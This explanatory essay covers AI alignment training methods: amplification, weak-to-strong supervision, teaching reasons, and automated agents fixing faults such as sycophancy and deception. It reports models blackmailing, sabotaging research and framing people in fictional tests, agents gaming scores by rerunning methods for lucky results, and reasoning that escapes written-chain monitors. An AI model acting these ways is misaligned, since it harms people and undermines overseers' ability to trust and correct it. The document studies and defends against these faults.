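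All of these methods pull the AI labels towards the human ones, even when the human ones are wrong. If raters share the teacher's bias towards flattery, even a perfect correction will reproduce it. The problem gets worse on harder tasks. The experts in *TASTE* often disagreed about research proposals, and a few hundred labels of that quality would be a poor basis for correcting the AI labels.

### Amplification

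Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed iterated amplification for tasks that a person can't judge unaided. It tries to make each new teacher better than the last student:

1. A person takes a hard question, such as whether a long business plan will work, and splits it into easier ones. Do the costs add up? How large is the market? What would a competitor do?
2. Copies of the current model answer the easier questions, and the person combines the answers. The person and the copies together form an amplified teacher, which is slower than the model but more capable.
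3. The developer trains a student to give the amplified teacher's answers directly.
4. The student takes over from the copies, and the process repeats with harder questions.

Splitting a question may also expose a reward error. A model that would praise the whole plan might still notice, when asked only about the costs, that they don't add up. Quality should rise over the generations if amplification adds more in each round than the student loses by copying imperfectly.

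Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei tested the idea in 2018 on five algorithmic tasks, such as finding the shortest path through a network, using a simple program in place of the person. The models learned to solve the tasks without seeing correct answers to the hard questions. Those tasks divide neatly into smaller ones with definite answers. Nobody knows how much of the judgement in a question about values would remain if the question were divided in the same way.

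Using many copies also creates more chances for error. Suppose each copy gives a badly wrong answer 1% of the time and one such answer spoils the final result. With ten easier questions, the amplified teacher fails 9.6% of the time, so the next student starts out far less reliable than its predecessor.

Christiano's remedy for this was reliability amplification, which builds a dependable system out of less dependable copies. In the simplest version, three copies answer each question and the system takes the majority answer. If the copies fail independently, the majority is wrong 0.03% of the time and the whole process fails in 0.3% of cases, less often than a single copy does.

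Voting doesn't help when all the copies get a question wrong. If half of each copy's failures are of this kind, the majority still fails on about 0.5% of the questions and the whole process on about 5%. A student that copies this process faithfully will fail on the same 5% every time. If the next round has ten questions, it will fail about 40% of the time, however many copies vote. Copies of one model have the same training and so the same reward error, so their failures on values are likely to be shared. Voting is also hard to use on free-form answers, because three essays are rarely the same.

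### Can a student surpass a weaker supervisor?

In 2023, Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when the supervisor is weaker than the student and nobody amplifies the supervisor. They fine-tuned large models on labels from much smaller ones, as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. They called the effect they were looking for weak-to-strong generalisation.

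The measure was the performance gap recovered. If the weak supervisor gets 60% of the answers right and the strong model gets 90% when trained on correct labels, the gap is 30 points. If the same strong model gets 75% when trained on the supervisor's labels, it has recovered half of the gap. If it copied every one of the supervisor's mistakes, it would recover none.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. On a set of standard language tasks, the largest student recovered about 25% of the gap when it learned from the smallest supervisor, and nearly 80% when the researchers changed the training to let it trust its own confident answers over the supervisor's. A likely explanation is that the student already knows much about the task from pretraining and uses the weak labels mostly to identify which task to do. Random mistakes in the labels are hard to predict from the content,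 so the student tends to ignore them.

Results were much worse for reward models trained to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer, the task closest to learning values. Ordinary fine-tuning recovered only about 10% of the gap. A supervisor's taste for long answers is systematic, so a capable student can easily learn it as part of the task. Burns and colleagues recognised that easily imitated errors would make the problem harder, and that future models may find human errors very easy to imitate.

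They also tried a chain of models, in which a small model supervises a slightly larger one, which supervises the next. This helped considerably with chess puzzles, where having the small model supervise a much larger one directly had worked badly, but it did little for the other tasks. Adding steps between a weak supervisor and a strong student therefore doesn't necessarily increase the accumulated error, though a chess puzzle has a correct answer that a better player is more likely to find.

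AI agents have since found much better training methods for at least one version of the problem. *Automated Alignment Researchers* (Anthropic, 2026) presents the work as a test of whether models can help supervise their more capable successors. *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* (Jengar, 2026) reports that human researchers recovered 23% of the gap in seven days, while nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 97% in five days for about $18,000. Calculating the recovered gap requires the correct answers, so this kind of search is possible only where someone already has them. A method found this way might also work on questions without known answers, but its score doesn't show that it will.

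### Teaching the reasons as well as the behaviour

A developer can also change what the teacher demonstrates. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to correct how Anthropic's models behaved in fictional test scenarios, where they sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in 22% of runs on average.

They first had Claude write about 10,000 examples of an AI in similar scenarios, and kept only those in which it behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate to 15%. They then generated new answers with added instructions that encouraged the model to think about ethics, and removed the instructions before training. The actions in the examples were the same as before, but the answers now explained them, and the rate fell to about 3%. Filtering with the preference model from Claude's RLHF worked worse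 than either, probably because that model also judged such situations poorly.

The most efficient training examples showed a model advising a user who faced an ethical dilemma, although the test looked nothing like this. About 3 million tokens of these examples reduced misbehaviour to around 1%, while examples modelled on the test took some 85 million tokens to reach the same rate. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the advice, then reviewed each conversation beside the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution and rewrote its answer. Without this review and rewrite, the rate was 19%. A teacher that misbehaved in 22% of runs could therefore produce a student that hardly ever did, provided the teacher revised its work against a written standard. The teacher acted badly under pressure but could still recognise a good answer.

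The experiments also show that training on examples that resemble a test can hide a fault from the developer while leaving most of it in place. The models did well on the test, but broader automated audits showed no corresponding improvement.

Another approach is to train on documents instead of conversations. Kutasov and colleagues used model-written texts about the constitution and stories about AI characters who behave well, none of them aimed at the test scenarios. The best mixture lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19% in a model that had only basic chat training. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning, although the researchers tested this only with training that also aimed at harmlessness. Claude's safety training had consisted almost entirely of conversations, and the researchers think this is why the model, when it had tools and a goal, fell back on what pretraining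 had taught it about AI characters, many of them from science fiction. A filter that deletes every answer on some subject leaves a similar gap in training.

Google DeepMind tried a similar combination on Gemini 3 Flash in June 2026, and the documents worked less well. Training on them made the model much better at stating the intended values, but the first versions often failed to act on those values in conversation. For weeks, the document training also damaged the model's other abilities. Training on example conversations worked more reliably, including in tests with tools and with persistent, hostile users.

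The conversations caused a separate problem when the team tried to teach Gemini to ask for clarification of unclear requests. Every example was reasonable, but the trained model asked for clarification of "What is 1+1?". Checking examples one at a time would not have caught this, because the fault was in how common the pattern was. The team now has a model scan the whole dataset for overused patterns. In one test, they deleted the examples that opened by validating the user's feelings, but this only reduced how often the student opened that way from 26% to 20%. Its score for encouraging delusions didn't change, so a test of that behaviour alone would have missed the habit.

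One reader of the post worried that a model might learn to write pleasant text about its character while behaving differently. Both companies tested what their models do with simulated tools, which partly addresses this concern. Lindsey (2026), who works on Anthropic's interpretability team, is more cautious than *Teaching Claude Why*. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov's team also saw narrow training fail, but they leave it unclear how often even the better methods will work in situations that nobody has tested.

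### AI agents that search for fixes

Both companies needed a lot of trial and error to find the right examples, but AI agents can now do this work cheaply. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) introduced an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak (a trick for getting past a model's safeguards). A larger study followed in August.

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents try to fix ten faults, including deception, sycophancy and reward hacking, in open models of 2 to 7 billion parameters. For up to 48 hours, each agent repeatedly proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour and saw its scores on several benchmarks. A separate benchmark, which the agents never saw, tested whether the improvement was general.

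The best methods reduced all ten faults, including on the hidden benchmarks, and kept working on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven faults for which the researchers had made proposals. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score and the researchers closed 20%. This comparison favours the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

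The rules of the experiment matter as much as the scores for whether errors are inherited. The agents weren't allowed to train the models on answers from the agents themselves or from any stronger model. About three quarters of the methods used the target model's own outputs instead. For sycophancy, nearly all of them trained the model on answers it had given without flattery. Claude therefore had few ways to pass on any faults it has through the text.

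The agents could still influence a model through their choice of method. Reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score, and none of these became a reported result. Some of the fixes also had side effects. The models' ability to follow precise instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them, and the check on general ability was too coarse to reject a loss of that size.

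In another test, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, spent about 60 hours working on a stronger one, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training. Using only about 2,400 examples, Sonnet raised the early version's score on an automated audit to 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Another Claude model usually judges such audits, so a fault that the whole family shares could go unnoticed.

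Chen and colleagues chose faults with good public benchmarks, and optimizing for a single benchmark did not produce a general improvement. They warn that the method has no target when a fault is new or rare, and that automated research is most dangerous where flawed human judgement would let its mistakes pass. Although an agent can remove a preference for flattery that someone has learned to measure, it can't search for a fix to a reward error that nobody has noticed.

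### What each remedy does and costs

Screening the training data is the easiest protection but one of the least reliable. Balcells Obeso and colleagues at Anthropic showed in October 2026 that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

| Remedy | Acts mainly on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Screening data | Detection, and passing on for visible faults | A model's time to read the data |
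| Correcting AI labels with human ones | Passing on and detection | A dollar or more per easy label, far more for expert work |
| Replacing suspect answers | Passing on | A second teacher, which brings its own errors |
| Restarting from the original model | Growth | Repeating earlier training |
| Keeping original data | Growth | Slower progress away from the original, good or bad |
| Iterated amplification | Passing on | A person's time and many model calls for each answer |
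| Weak-to-strong training | Passing on | A student that already knows more than its supervisor |
| Teaching principles and reasons | Passing on | Millions of tokens of carefully revised text |
| Automated research | Passing on, for faults with a benchmark | About $4 an hour per agent, plus computing and good benchmarks |

Anything that reduces the errors passed to the student in every generation also slows their growth, but a method can slow growth without reducing the errors passed on. For example, a developer who restarts each time can still pass the same error to every new model.

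Repair and detection can also interfere with each other. A good score on a test means less once a developer has trained the model on similar examples, which is why the automated researchers never saw the final benchmark. Reading a model's written reasoning is also becoming less useful. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing down its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so Anthropic's team is putting more work into monitors that read internal activity.

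A random human check is the only method in the table that can reveal a common fault without anyone naming it first, since people just say which answer they prefer. For easy questions, 300 judgements might cost a few hundred dollars, but if each takes an expert an hour at $150, the rate Chen's team paid, they cost $45,000. A sample of that size would still miss most rare faults. If the AI judge goes badly wrong on one pair in a thousand, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing no example.
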